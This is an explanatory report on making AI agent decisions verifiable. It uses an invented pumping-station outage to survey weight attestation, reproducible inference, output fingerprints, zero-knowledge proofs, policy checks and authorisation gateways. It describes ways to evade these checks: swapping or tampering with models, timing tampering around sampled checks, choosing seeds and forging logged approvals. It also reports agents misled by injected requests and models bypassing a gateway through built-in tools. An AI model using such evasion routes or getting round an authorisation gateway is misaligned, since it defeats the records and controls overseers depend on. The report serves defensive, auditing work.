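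None of this stops an owner who can replace the loader. The design in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) puts the expected digests inside a software image that the hardware measures. The loader checks the weights, tokenizer and configuration against those digests before the model can start, and anyone who edits the digests also changes the measurement. Both the file check and the hardware measurement are necessary because, as Microsoft points out, an approved system can still load a poisoned file, and a sound file can run on a compromised system.

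The model then stays in memory, perhaps for months. *Trusted Model Environment* computes the weights digest once at start-up and reuses it for every later output. Reusing the digest is reasonable inside protected memory, but on an ordinary computer an administrator might be able to change the weights after loading. If the station's harness last started just before the link failed, the digest in record 4,182 was almost 35 hours old. Each record could at least include the time of the last hash, so nobody mistakes an old check for a fresh one.

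The harness could also check the memory again while the model runs. If it divided the 4 GB into 120 pieces and hashed one after each decision, it would cover the whole model every hour, adding less than a second per decision at 50 MB a second. If the inference software rounds or rearranges the weights as it loads them, the memory would not match the signed file, and the supplier would need to provide digests from a clean load on the same software. A fixed schedule would let an attacker restore each piece just before it was checked. Choosing pieces at random would help, but only if the attacker could not control the program that chose them.

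### Protected checks on the device

Some researchers therefore move the check into a part of the chip that ordinary software cannot reach. The simplest design runs the whole model there. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), the protected side of an Arm processor verifies the model's signature, decrypts the model and runs it, so ordinary software cannot swap the file after the check.

A language model is far too large for the protected memory on such devices, which *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts at 10 to 32 MB. The model can be fed through in segments, but this is slow. In the paper's tests, it added an average of 473% to the time per unit of text for models stored at four bits per weight, and 626% at eight bits.

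AttestLLM leaves the model in ordinary memory and checks samples of it:

1. Before delivery, the device's vendor adjusts each layer of the model slightly, so that its response to secret test inputs contains a watermark.
2. After every 100 tokens (word fragments) that the model produces, protected software picks a few layers at random and looks for the watermark.
3. If a layer fails, the software stops the model.

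The checks added 9.3% to the time and 7.3% to the energy on an eight-core Arm computer running models of 1 to 15 billion parameters at four bits per weight. At eight bits, they added 8.3% and 7.0%.

Sampling keeps the cost down, but it can miss a change. The chance that tampering escapes is:

P = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]ʳ

L is the number of layers, t the number altered, k the number checked each time and r the number of checks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If an attacker alters four of 36 layers and each check covers four, the tampering escapes a single check 61% of the time and all of ten checks 0.7% of the time. If the attacker alters only one layer, those figures rise to 89% and 31%.

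Ten checks require 1,000 tokens. If the station's model used 20 tokens per decision, it would be checked once every five decisions, and record 4,182 could easily fall between two checks. Zhang and colleagues also designed the system to stop resellers from replacing a vendor's model, and they trust the operating system, but the station's owner controls the operating system and is one of the suspects. A passed check would show only that the sampled layers had the vendor's watermark, which is less specific than a digest of the exact file.

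Kiri and colleagues tie the evidence to a single decision. On their microcontroller, the protected part of the chip checks the program and the model, turns off interrupts so that no other software can interfere, and lets the program read its sensor and run the model. If the run finishes, the chip signs a statement covering the program, the model's identifier and the output. This added 0.83 milliseconds to a run of about 1.2 seconds, plus 230 milliseconds for the signature. The added time would fit comfortably between two of the station's decisions.

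This design comes closest to what the supplier wants from record 4,182. But the test model recognised images and took up only 76 KB, about one fifty-thousandth of 4 GB. Kiri and colleagues also assume that the model's provider is honest and that nobody physically tampers with the chip. Both assumptions are in dispute, because the station's owner suspects the provider and has the chip in its own building.

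### Hosted models

The station at least has the model's files. A company that uses a closed model over the internet cannot hash the model, because the weights stay with the provider. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, note that such customers have no guarantee that the intended model produced a response. Providers could save money by substituting a cheaper model, and according to *FlashProve-Next*, customers cannot detect occasional substitutions from the visible text alone.

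The sample record in *TRACE*, the hardware-based format, includes a weights digest for a closed commercial model, listed as "claude-sonnet-4-6" from Anthropic. The documentation describes each field in the record as "independently verifiable" but does not specify who computes the digest.

Unless Anthropic gave it the weights, the business running the sample's payments agent could not compute their digest and could only copy one that Anthropic supplied. The AMD processor named in the sample could help if the weights were on the same machine, but if the agent reached the model over the internet, the processor could measure only the agent's side of the connection. That leaves Anthropic, a cloud company that hosts the readable weights for it, or an auditor with access to them to compute the digest. The sample's digest is truncated, as is common in documentation, so it is not evidence that anyone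 has computed one.

For a hosted model, the digest field repeats what the provider reported. As with a sensor that signs its own readings, the report is more trustworthy if the provider signs it. If the provider signed a statement linking the digest to a particular request and response, it could not later name a different model for that response, and an auditor with access to the weights could check the digest against them. A good format would have separate fields for a digest that the harness computed and an identity that the provider reported, but the TRACE sample has a single digest field.

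Providers can also let customers run closed models on their own machines without revealing the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes an arrangement in which the provider sends encrypted files and releases the key only to a system that passes hardware attestation. The customer can hash the encrypted files, but only the program inside the protected memory can hash the weights themselves. Li and colleagues' server handles its private adapter this way. If the pumping station's supplier wanted to keep the model secret, the station could do the same, provided its computer had a suitable chip and received the key before the link failed.

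Efficiently verifying the identity of a closed model that stays on the provider's servers is an open problem, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the security of hosted models. The possible solutions it lists include attestation of the provider's servers and cryptographic proofs about the computation, both of which require the provider's cooperation.

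## Can anyone check later that this model produced this output?

The weights digest in record 4,182 identifies a model file, but only the harness's own report links that file to the decision to open V-12. A verifier who has the model, the input and the output can test that link by running the model again, checking many outputs for statistical signs that a different model was used, or asking for a mathematical proof of the calculation.

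### Running the model again

The regulator could load the supplier's copy of the model, give it the readings from 03:14 and see whether it opens V-12. To make this possible, the station must keep the full readings and prompt as well as their hashes. At 10 KB per decision, the inputs for the whole outage would take up about 86 MB, which even a small computer can store. The harder problem is that an honest rerun can give a different answer.

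One cause of variation between runs is deliberate random sampling. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the draw. With the temperature setting at zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

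Answers can vary even at temperature zero, because computers round as they add. Most models use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result:

```
(0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 = 0
0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) = 0.1
```

In the first line, 0.1 is so small beside 10^20 that it is lost in rounding. A model adds up millions of products for each token, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits those sums among many small processing units. A different split changes the last digits of the scores. If "open" and "hold" have almost equal scores, it can also change the decision.

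The split usually changes because of batching, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. A server handles several customers' requests together, and its software splits the sums differently for different batch sizes, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the server was. The company asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

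*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a rounding difference in an early token can lead a reasoning model to produce a different chain of thought. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that changes in batch size and GPUs shifted the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model by up to nine percentage points.

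Making output repeatable slows a busy server somewhat. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 replies from a smaller model took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 42 with kernels that make output repeatable. SGLang, a widely used serving program, later cut the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could slow a whole batch by 56%, and suggested that this was why companies mostly kept such modes for debugging and verification. By September, vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek had brought these modes into production software, according to *Vosti* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls the overhead negligible for generating text, though that is the developer's own assessment. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) mostly use the ordinary kernels and keep the batch shape constant instead.

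The pumping station avoids most of this trouble. Its computer handles one decision at a time, so the batch size is always one. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested what else has to stay the same on ordinary, unmodified software. Reruns matched to the last bit when these were fixed:

- the model of GPU (two cards of the same model agreed);
- the versions of the software and its libraries;
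- the number format of the weights;
- the number of GPUs that share each calculation;
- the batch size.

The exceptions were some models with weights stored as small integers. Their kernels added partial results in whatever order they arrived, so even two runs on the same machine differed. One of these models became repeatable when Cankaya switched it to a different kernel.

Everything on the list except the batch size stays fixed while a system runs, so the station could record those items once, at start-up. A server whose batch size changes would also need to store that size, a single whole number, each time it runs the model. With this information, nobody can blame a failed match on rounding, so the match works as a pass-or-fail test in a dispute.

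The regulator may not own the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor, and validated it on single blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model and on one full pass. *Hawkeye* (2026) does the same for matrix multiplication, the main operation in a model, with a 100% success rate on large matrices. Neither helps much with a small industrial computer that has no such GPU. The station's cheapest solution is probably to buy two identical computers and give one to the regulator.

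Another option is to avoid floating-point numbers. Integers add up to the same total in any order, so *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) converted models to run entirely on integers. A model with half a billion parameters then gave identical scores on an Apple laptop-class chip and an AMD server chip. Processing 512 tokens took 11.4 seconds, which would fit between two of the station's decisions, but both chips are far more powerful than a typical industrial controller. The converted model also differs slightly from the original. Its top choice matched the floating-point version's at 509 of 512 positions, and the other three were near-ties. The station would have to run the integer version from the start, because an integer rerun of a floating-point decision could give a different result at a near-tie.

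### Checks that allow for rounding

If the hardware or software can't be matched, the verifier needs a test that accepts small differences and rejects large ones. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, do this with a fingerprint of the model's internal values:

1. Every 32 tokens, the software takes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, which rounding affects least.
2. It packs their positions and sizes into 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.
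3. The verifier passes the finished text through the model in one go, which is much faster than generating it.
4. The verifier compares the new values with the fingerprint and rejects the output if more than 38 of the 128 differ in scale, or if their remaining digits differ too much.

In tests by Ong and colleagues, honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatches. Checking the output with a different model produced at least 125, and a hidden change to the system prompt produced at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, but this probably overstates its accuracy, because Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing some of the same results. They also found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and expect small prompt changes or slight retraining to be much harder to detect.

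*TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that TOPLOC misses some changes that leave the last layer almost intact, such as swapping a name in the prompt. In a pumping station's prompt, swapping "V-11" for "V-12" could go undetected in the same way, and it would change which valve opens.

The fingerprint also leaves out the step where the software picks a token. Someone at the station could type "open V-12", run the correct model over those words and store a fingerprint that passes. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, close this gap with a method called Token-DiFR, which checks the choice itself. The verifier uses the recorded seed to recreate the random number g that the software added to each token's score, and computes:

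- z = score + temperature × g, for every possible token
- gap = (highest z) − (z of the recorded token)

The gap is zero when the verifier would have picked the same token. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. A small gap probably comes from rounding, while a large one suggests a different model, input or setting.

Token-DiFR needs only the text, the seed and the settings, not a fingerprint. After 300 tokens, with false alarms limited to 1%, it scored above 0.999 out of 1 at distinguishing a model with 4-bit weights from the 16-bit original. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. If the station's model used 20 tokens per decision, 300 tokens would cover 15 decisions and 5,000 would cover 250, or about two hours of operation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that, at that size, the result applies to the batch as a whole and not to any single output in it.

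Record 4,182 can still clearly fail a check on its own. If the supplier's model, given the same readings and seed, strongly favours "hold" rather than opening the valve, something in the record is wrong. A match is weaker evidence, because many other models would also open the valve at that pressure. Karvonen and colleagues found that slightly misconfigured models often produced more than 95% of the expected tokens.

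The seed also needs protection. An owner who could choose it freely might try different seeds until the correct model happened to open V-12, and the record would then pass. The parties could agree on a list of seeds before an outage, or set the temperature to zero, where Token-DiFR needs no seed.

Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, is more useful for single decisions. Like TOPLOC, it compresses the model's internal values into a fingerprint, and it detected 4-bit weights from as few as two tokens. To detect a subtler change on one 8-billion-parameter model at the same 0.999 standard, it needed 0.31 bytes per token, compared with TOPLOC's 0.63. Like TOPLOC, it can't check how the software picked the token, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using it with Token-DiFR when the stakes are high.

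A small offline computer can do all of this, provided the harness can read the model's internal values. TOPLOC added 0.26 milliseconds per token in a test on a 13-billion-parameter model. Storing one fingerprint for each prompt and one for each short answer would take about 4.5 MB for 8,640 decisions. The rerun can wait until someone disputes a decision, and it can be done on a bigger machine. But the verifier must have the weights, so customers of a closed model cannot use these methods unless the provider gives an auditor access.

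### Looking for a substitute in the outputs

A customer without the weights can only study the model's outputs. These can differ from what the model should produce even when nobody cheats. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the tool calls from some companies serving the Kimi K2 model were only 61 to 72% similar to those of the reference version. They also cite a bug at Anthropic that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks.

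Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the main ways of spotting a substitute:

| Test | What Cai and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's style | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, when the substitute was an 8-bit version of the same model |
| Ask the model what it is | It gave a family name at best, and a hidden instruction could often make it claim to be another model |
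| Compare two sets of answers statistically | No better than chance once the provider substituted only a fifth of the answers |
| Run a standard exam | 78.17% for one large model and 77.84% for its 8-bit version |
| Compare exact answers at temperature zero | No exact matches between online services and a local copy, in 100 questions |

The classifier is much better at telling unrelated models apart, with about 98% accuracy in earlier work. Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log probabilities, the model's scores for each token, but many providers do not reveal them. A provider can also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

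Tests from 2026 improve on some of this. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that uses 80 answers and flags 78% of full substitutions, but only 8% of honest services that had slightly changed the temperature. It also flags 61% of services that ran the right model with a different amount of reasoning effort, so a positive result is a reason to investigate but far from proof. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models and also estimates what share of requests went to a substitute, though even an exact share would not identify which requests those were.

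These tests need many outputs because two competent models usually make the same decision. Suppose that in some situation the supplier's model opens V-12 90% of the time and a substitute opens it 80% of the time. One opening favours the supplier's model by 0.9 to 0.8, or 1.125 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Starting from even odds, the regulator would need around 125 decisions in that situation, whether or not V-12 was opened, to reach 100 to 1. If someone at the station swapped the model for a single decision, these tests would not detect it, because the other 8,639 decisions would look normal.

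Such tests need nothing from the device itself, so even the smallest one can support them. But new questions sent to the station in July test only the model it has in July. To check the model it had in June, the auditor must use the stored inputs and outputs, and anyone who also has the weights is better off rerunning the model.

### Proving the calculation without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here, the statement is that a particular model gives a particular output for a particular input. The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that the proof can keep the weights, the input, or both secret. This suits a supplier who wants to answer the regulator without handing over the model.

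To make such a proof, software first turns the network into equations:

1. It rounds the weights and all intermediate values to whole numbers.
2. It writes each sum as an equation. With weights 3 and 2 and inputs 4 and 5, the result is 22, so 3×4 + 2×5 − 22 = 0.
3. For steps that are awkward to write as sums and products, it makes a table of permitted input and output pairs. The proof must show that each pair used is in the table.
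4. The prover publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, then runs the model and fills in every unknown in the equations.
5. The prover combines the equations into polynomials and proves their values at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so among an enormous number of possible points a false claim has almost no chance of passing.
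6. The verifier checks the short proof against the commitment, the input and the output.

A tool called EZKL automates the conversion for models exported from common software, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) describes another tool, DeepProve, which combines the polynomial checks with lookup tables to prove that a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, produced a given output.

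The third step tends to take the most time for language models, especially with long inputs. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves runs of a model as part of proving its training, more than half the time went on softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions.

Proofs have become much faster for small networks. *Toward Web 4.0* reports that an older system took 88.3 seconds to prove one run of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, and that a newer one, zkPyTorch, took 2.2 seconds. Proofs for language models are still slow. The timings below, which include DeepProve's from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), come from different machines and tasks, so they show the scale but don't rank the systems.

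| Model | Calculation | Time to make the proof | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (0.12 billion parameters) | 16 tokens | 104 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| GPT-2 Large (0.77 billion) | 16 tokens | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Four models of 1 to 2 billion | 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| A 13-billion model | 512 tokens | 131 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| Llama-2-7B | One full run | 388 seconds | Anchuri and colleagues |
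| Llama-3 8B | One token | 150 seconds | *Toward Web 4.0* |

Checking is far cheaper. Anchuri and colleagues measured 2.36 seconds to check the Llama-2-7B proof, which took up 183 kB. (Ong and colleagues list 803 seconds to check a proof for the 13-billion version, but Karvonen and colleagues give the same figure as the time to make it, which fits the other measurements better.)

A small offline device could therefore check proofs but could not generate them fast enough. Even with GPT-2 Small and the 32 processor threads used for the first row, proving all 8,640 decisions would take more than ten days. The station could instead keep its inputs and have a larger machine prove only record 4,182. *NanoZK* (2026) would let several machines share the work, because it proves each layer of the model separately and links the layers with hashes.

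The supplier has to publish its commitment to the weights before the dispute, or it could commit to a more convenient model afterwards. The station also has to run the rounded, whole-number version of the model, because that is the version the proof covers. If the station ran the floating-point version, the supplier could prove a correct calculation that differs from the one behind the decision.

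Anchuri and colleagues offer a compromise that needs less computation. Their prover commits to all the intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those on a path through the network. The verifier needs about 12 milliseconds. However, the proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB, and exposes some of the weights and internal values. If the supplier is willing to show the regulator the whole model in confidence, rerunning the model is simpler than either kind of proof.

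### What a correct calculation cannot settle

A rerun or a proof made in July shows what the supplier's model does with a given input, but not that the station's computer ran that model at 03:14 on 3 June, since anyone with the model could have produced the same output later. The regulator still depends on the signed record, and on whoever held an early copy of it, to establish when the model ran.

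The calculation also starts from whatever input the harness stored. If someone fed a false pressure reading into the sensor wires, the supplier's model would open V-12 in June and again in every rerun, and a zero-knowledge proof of the decision would still be valid. If the reading was true and the model misjudged it, a rerun would reproduce the mistake. That would clear the station of swapping the model, but the owner could still blame the model for opening the valve.

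## How can a record show which policy authorised the action?

The right model can calculate correctly and still open a valve that it had no permission to open. Record 4,182 from the invented pumping station lists policy W-3, version 5, with the result "allowed", but "policy" could mean any of these:

- a written document, such as a page in the station's manual about when to open V-12;
- a file of rules that software applies to each proposed action;
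- a grant, which is a permission for a particular action, such as opening V-12 that night, that a person approves through an authorisation service.

Rule files, prose policies and grants of permission each need different evidence. Software can apply a rule file again years later and get the same answer, but it can't do that with a policy written in prose. A grant depends on who gave it, when, and for exactly what.

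### Repeating the check

Suppose the rule file for W-3, version 5 contains these two lines, written in Amazon's policy language Cedar, with the pressure in millibars:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"open_V12", resource)
when { context.pressure_mbar >= 4500 };
```

Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits, so V-12 stays shut below 4,500 millibars. Suppose also that the stored reading for 03:14 is 4,620. The regulator can then repeat the check:

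1. Hash the rule file and compare the result with the policy digest in record 4,182.
2. Hash the stored readings and compare the result with the input hash.
3. Apply the rule: 4,620 ≥ 4,500, so the answer is "allow".
4. Compare that answer with the policy result in the record.

The digest matters because a version number is only a label. If version 4 had a threshold of 4,700, it would have refused the same opening. An owner who wanted to hide a violation could lower the threshold in July and still call the file version 5. The edited file would then match the version number in the record but not the digest, unless the owner also changed the record and signed it again.

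Comparing two whole numbers gives the same answer on any computer, whereas rerunning a language model can give a different answer because of rounding. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, relies on this consistency, called determinism, to let an outsider reproduce a decision from its recorded inputs. Reproduction fails if the rule uses anything the record leaves out, such as the time of day or a web page that has since changed. Rampalli (2026), in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*, extends a record format whose basic check must not use a model, the network or a heuristic that depends on the clock.

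A policy check is harder to repeat when a rule depends on earlier actions. Suppose W-3 also limited V-12 to two openings an hour. The regulator would need the number of openings since 02:14, and could calculate it from earlier records only if none were missing. A useful policy may still need such rules, because many harmful sequences consist of steps that are harmless separately. Tallam gives the example of an agent that reads confidential material and later sends a message outside the company. Ordinary policy software checks each request separately and would allow both steps.

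The digest must also cover every rule that the software applied. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an authorisation gateway, a program that approves or refuses an agent's actions. In this gateway, a user's policy overrides a workspace policy, which overrides a built-in default. If the station used this arrangement, someone could add an override that permits V-12 at 3,000 millibars, and the records would still list the correct digest of W-3. Hashing the combined rules would expose the override. The record should also name the version of the policy software, since a bug fix could change how it interprets a rule.

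None of this ensures that the rule is a good one. If an engineer typed 4,500 instead of 5,400, the regulator's check would reproduce the mistake. Salfeld-Nebgen's design likewise enforces whatever policy the organisation writes, and the organisation is responsible for getting it right.

### Where the check runs

The regulator's check also does not show whether the station ran the same check before the valve moved. The harness could open V-12 first and write "allowed" afterwards, with the correct digest and pressure, and the regulator's check would still give the same result. A policy result is good evidence only if the valve could not have moved without it, which depends on where the check runs.

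| Where the check runs | What this prevents | How V-12 could still open unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Ordinary mistakes by the model | Anyone who controls the harness can skip the check |
| In a separate process on the same computer | A faulty harness rewriting the rules | An administrator can stop or replace the process |
| On another machine | Anyone who controls only the agent's computer changing the rules | The valve accepts a command by another route |

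Kodathala's gateway is of the last kind. It runs on a machine for which the agent has no login, and it checks who is asking as well as what they want. Each user shares a secret key with the gateway and attaches a tag to every message:

tag = HMAC(key, {user, session, SHA-256(message), nonce, time})

HMAC is a standard way to combine a secret key with data, and a nonce is a random value used once. The gateway rejects a message if its HMAC tag is wrong, its nonce has appeared before, or its timestamp is off by more than 300 seconds. The sender of the latest valid message becomes the active user, and the agent must cite that message with every tool call. A document containing the words "the owner has approved this" therefore gives the agent no extra authority.

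The gateway then checks, in order, whether the user's role may use the tool, whether the arguments (such as a file path or a recipient) are acceptable, and whether the user has exceeded a rate limit. It adds the decision to a hash-chained log and returns a reason with each refusal. A reason such as "role_not_in_allowlist:member" helps an auditor more than a bare "denied".

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks adapted from a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents. Among the 14 models that completed every attack, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this result is less impressive than it sounds, because the policy reserved those tools for the owner and every request came from someone else.

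In a more informative comparison from the same study, the full design blocked all nine cases, while a version that checked arguments but not identity blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner could legitimately use, so only the identity check could distinguish the impostor from the owner. Kodathala rebuilt the rival designs' rules instead of running their software, so the result supports the identity check but does not rank the products.

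The gateway also blocks some legitimate actions. On banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, it blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee. Both models tested completed 80% of ordinary tasks with the gateway, down from 100% without it. Neither model had let an attack succeed without the gateway, so it added little protection on this benchmark.

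Each decision took between 0.006 and 0.030 milliseconds, apparently excluding the time needed to reach another machine over a network. The station could not have reached an outside gateway at any point during the outage, so the second machine would have to be on site. The valve's own controller might be the best choice. While offline, the station could also go on using a policy that head office had since withdrawn.

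A gateway protects only the routes that pass through it. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two agent programs switched on, the model used them to carry out the sensitive action without contacting the gateway. The strongest remedy is for the gateway to hold the passwords and add them to a command only after approving it. At the station, V-12's controller would accept only commands with a credential that the policy machine holds. Someone could still turn the valve by hand or connect a laptop to the controller, and an investigator couldn't rule that out from the gateway's log.

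The regulator also has reason for caution because the gateway has a copy of each user's key, so whoever runs it could create a valid tag for a message that nobody sent. Kodathala concedes that the log would not satisfy an outside judge who distrusts the operator. The regulator is in that position, so the station's staff would need to sign their instructions with their own private keys.

### Evidence for the facts in a rule

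W-3 allowed the opening because the pressure was 4,620 millibars, and so far the only evidence for that number comes from the harness. Salfeld-Nebgen proposes that an agent collect signed evidence for each fact in a rule before it takes a high-risk action. The proposal is based on how people already control such actions. In the United States, for example, a prescription for a controlled drug needs a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration for the doctor, each from a different source.

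The process has four steps:

1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. A central service, the hub, returns a random "intent identifier" and a list of the facts it needs.
2. The agent asks independent sources to check those facts. Each source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, makes sure nothing is missing, and applies a Cedar rule to the signed facts.
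4. If the rule allows the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It logs the decision with all the evidence.

In one example, an agent tries to release new software. The rule requires that the automated tests have passed and cover at least 80% of the code, that two people have approved the change, that no review comments remain open, and that a scan has found no serious vulnerabilities. The agent delivers the evidence but can't forge it, because it has none of the sources' keys.

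At the station, the pressure sensor would sign the reading of 4,620 together with the identifier for this opening of V-12. The harness then couldn't reuse that reading for another opening, which Farley's format would allow. The sensor would need to receive an identifier and sign a reply, which many simple sensors can't do.

The pressure could still fall to 4,400 after the sensor replies and before the valve opens. A short expiry time limits that delay but doesn't eliminate it. The hub also checks only that the sensor signed the reading, so it would accept a wrong reading from a faulty sensor. Salfeld-Nebgen published a working demonstration but no measurements, so it is unknown how fast the process is or how well it resists attack. Collecting several signatures is probably too slow for a busy agent's routine actions, but the station could require them only for opening valves and not for the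 many decisions that change nothing.

### A logged confirmation is not a grant

Some policies require a person's approval as well as a satisfied rule. Many agents ask for that approval in their own chat window and log the reply themselves. Zhao uses two invented emails to show why such a log entry is weak evidence.

A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. Policy P-7, version 3, covers every email that leaves the firm with an attachment. Before the agent sends one, a person must sign in to a separate authorisation server and approve a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent sends email tx-19 on 4 March and tx-23 on 6 March.

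| Record | tx-19 | tx-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | Names grant g-5531 | Shows a confirmation under the account "alvarez" in the chat window, and no grant |
| Authorisation server's log | "alvarez" approved g-5531 at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and attachment | Has no grant that covers the email |
| Mail gateway's log | Delivery at 10:02:15, with a matching hash | Delivery to an outside address, with a matching hash |
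| Finding | Met P-7 | Violated P-7, if the server's log is complete |

The agent's software wrote the tx-23 entry and could have done so without a click, though Alvarez may well have clicked "yes" and may have wanted the email sent. For tx-19, records from three separate systems match, and the agent controls only one of those systems.

A missing grant proves a violation only if the server's log is complete. In a third case, tx-31, the firm lost an hour of that log while moving its storage. The agent's log contains no grant for this email. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", because someone may have approved a grant that no longer appears in any record.

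Zhao also proves a general version of the point. The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it write their own records, while independent systems such as the authorisation server record accurately what passes through them. A rule for deciding claims is "sound" if it never returns a wrong "supported" or "contradicted". The proof rests on a simple observation about two possible histories, w₁ and w₂:

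- if records(w₁) = records(w₂),
- and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂,
- then a sound rule must return "undecidable".

Either definite verdict would be wrong in one of the histories, and the rule has no way to tell them apart.

No sound rule can return "supported" for the claim that a person approved every action, including the arguments that determine its effect, if the independent records are missing such an approval for even one action. Consider two histories that differ only in whether a person gave that approval. The independent records are the same in both because they never showed the approval, and the agent's own log can be the same because the agent can log an approval that nobody gave. A rule that returned "supported" from these records would therefore also return it for the history in which the claim is false.

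The same argument applies when an independent record omits a value. If the server had recorded that Alvarez approved an email to a certain lawyer, but not which attachment, Alvarez could have approved a different file and the record would be the same. Likewise, a grant to "operate valves" would not help settle the dispute over V-12.

The proof relies heavily on its assumptions. For example, it assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account holder, so it doesn't cover a colleague who approves a request from Alvarez's unlocked computer. Neither a click nor a grant shows that the approver understood the request.

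Nobody at the station could have approved a decision every 30 seconds for three days. Zhao's policy allows one grant to cover a batch of actions, and Zhao warns that approving them one at a time may encourage people to accept whatever the machine proposes. Before an outage, an engineer could approve a grant to open only V-12, at 4,500 millibars or more, until a stated date. The regulator could then check every recorded opening against that grant. The engineer would also have had time to read the grant, but might not have understood it.

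### Delegation from a person to an agent

A grant is useful to outsiders only if they can tell who gave it and to which agent. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has permitted the specific action. They propose a signed credential that identifies the agent and the person and lists the agent's permissions and limits.

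The limits stated in an agent's credential matter as much as the permissions. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it every patient record. One record is a video, which the agent can't process, so it makes a diagnosis without it. If the credential had stated that the agent could read only text, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

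South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0, the system behind the screens where you choose whether an app may see your calendar. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, among others, also builds on OAuth 2.0. It describes a framework called AIMS (Agent Identity Management System). A person signs in to an authorisation server and approves a request, and the server issues an access token that names both the person and the agent. The agent presents the token to any tool it tries to use.

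AIMS supports the distinction between tx-19 and tx-23. A confirmation in the agent's own interface is not an authorisation, and the agent must tie it to a grant from the server before acting. The server can also ask the person directly, for example through a phone notification. Kasselman and colleagues note that the existing protocol for this is poorly suited to approvals in the middle of a task. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an insiders' account of how the draft came about, argues that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a "standards gap", but mid-task approval looks like an exception.

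Three details of AIMS affect what a record can show:

- An agent can also get a token on its own behalf, with no person involved. A record that says only "valid token" does not distinguish this from a person's approval. Zhao's policy P-7 excludes such tokens.
- An ordinary access token often covers many actions. A "transaction token" is tied to one transaction and its details, such as the amount of a payment, and is not valid if they change. A token of this kind for V-12 would not open V-11.
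- The minimum audit record includes the agent, the person, the tool, the action and the decision, but not the action's arguments, as Zhao points out. A log could meet the requirement with "open valve: allowed" and never identify the valve.

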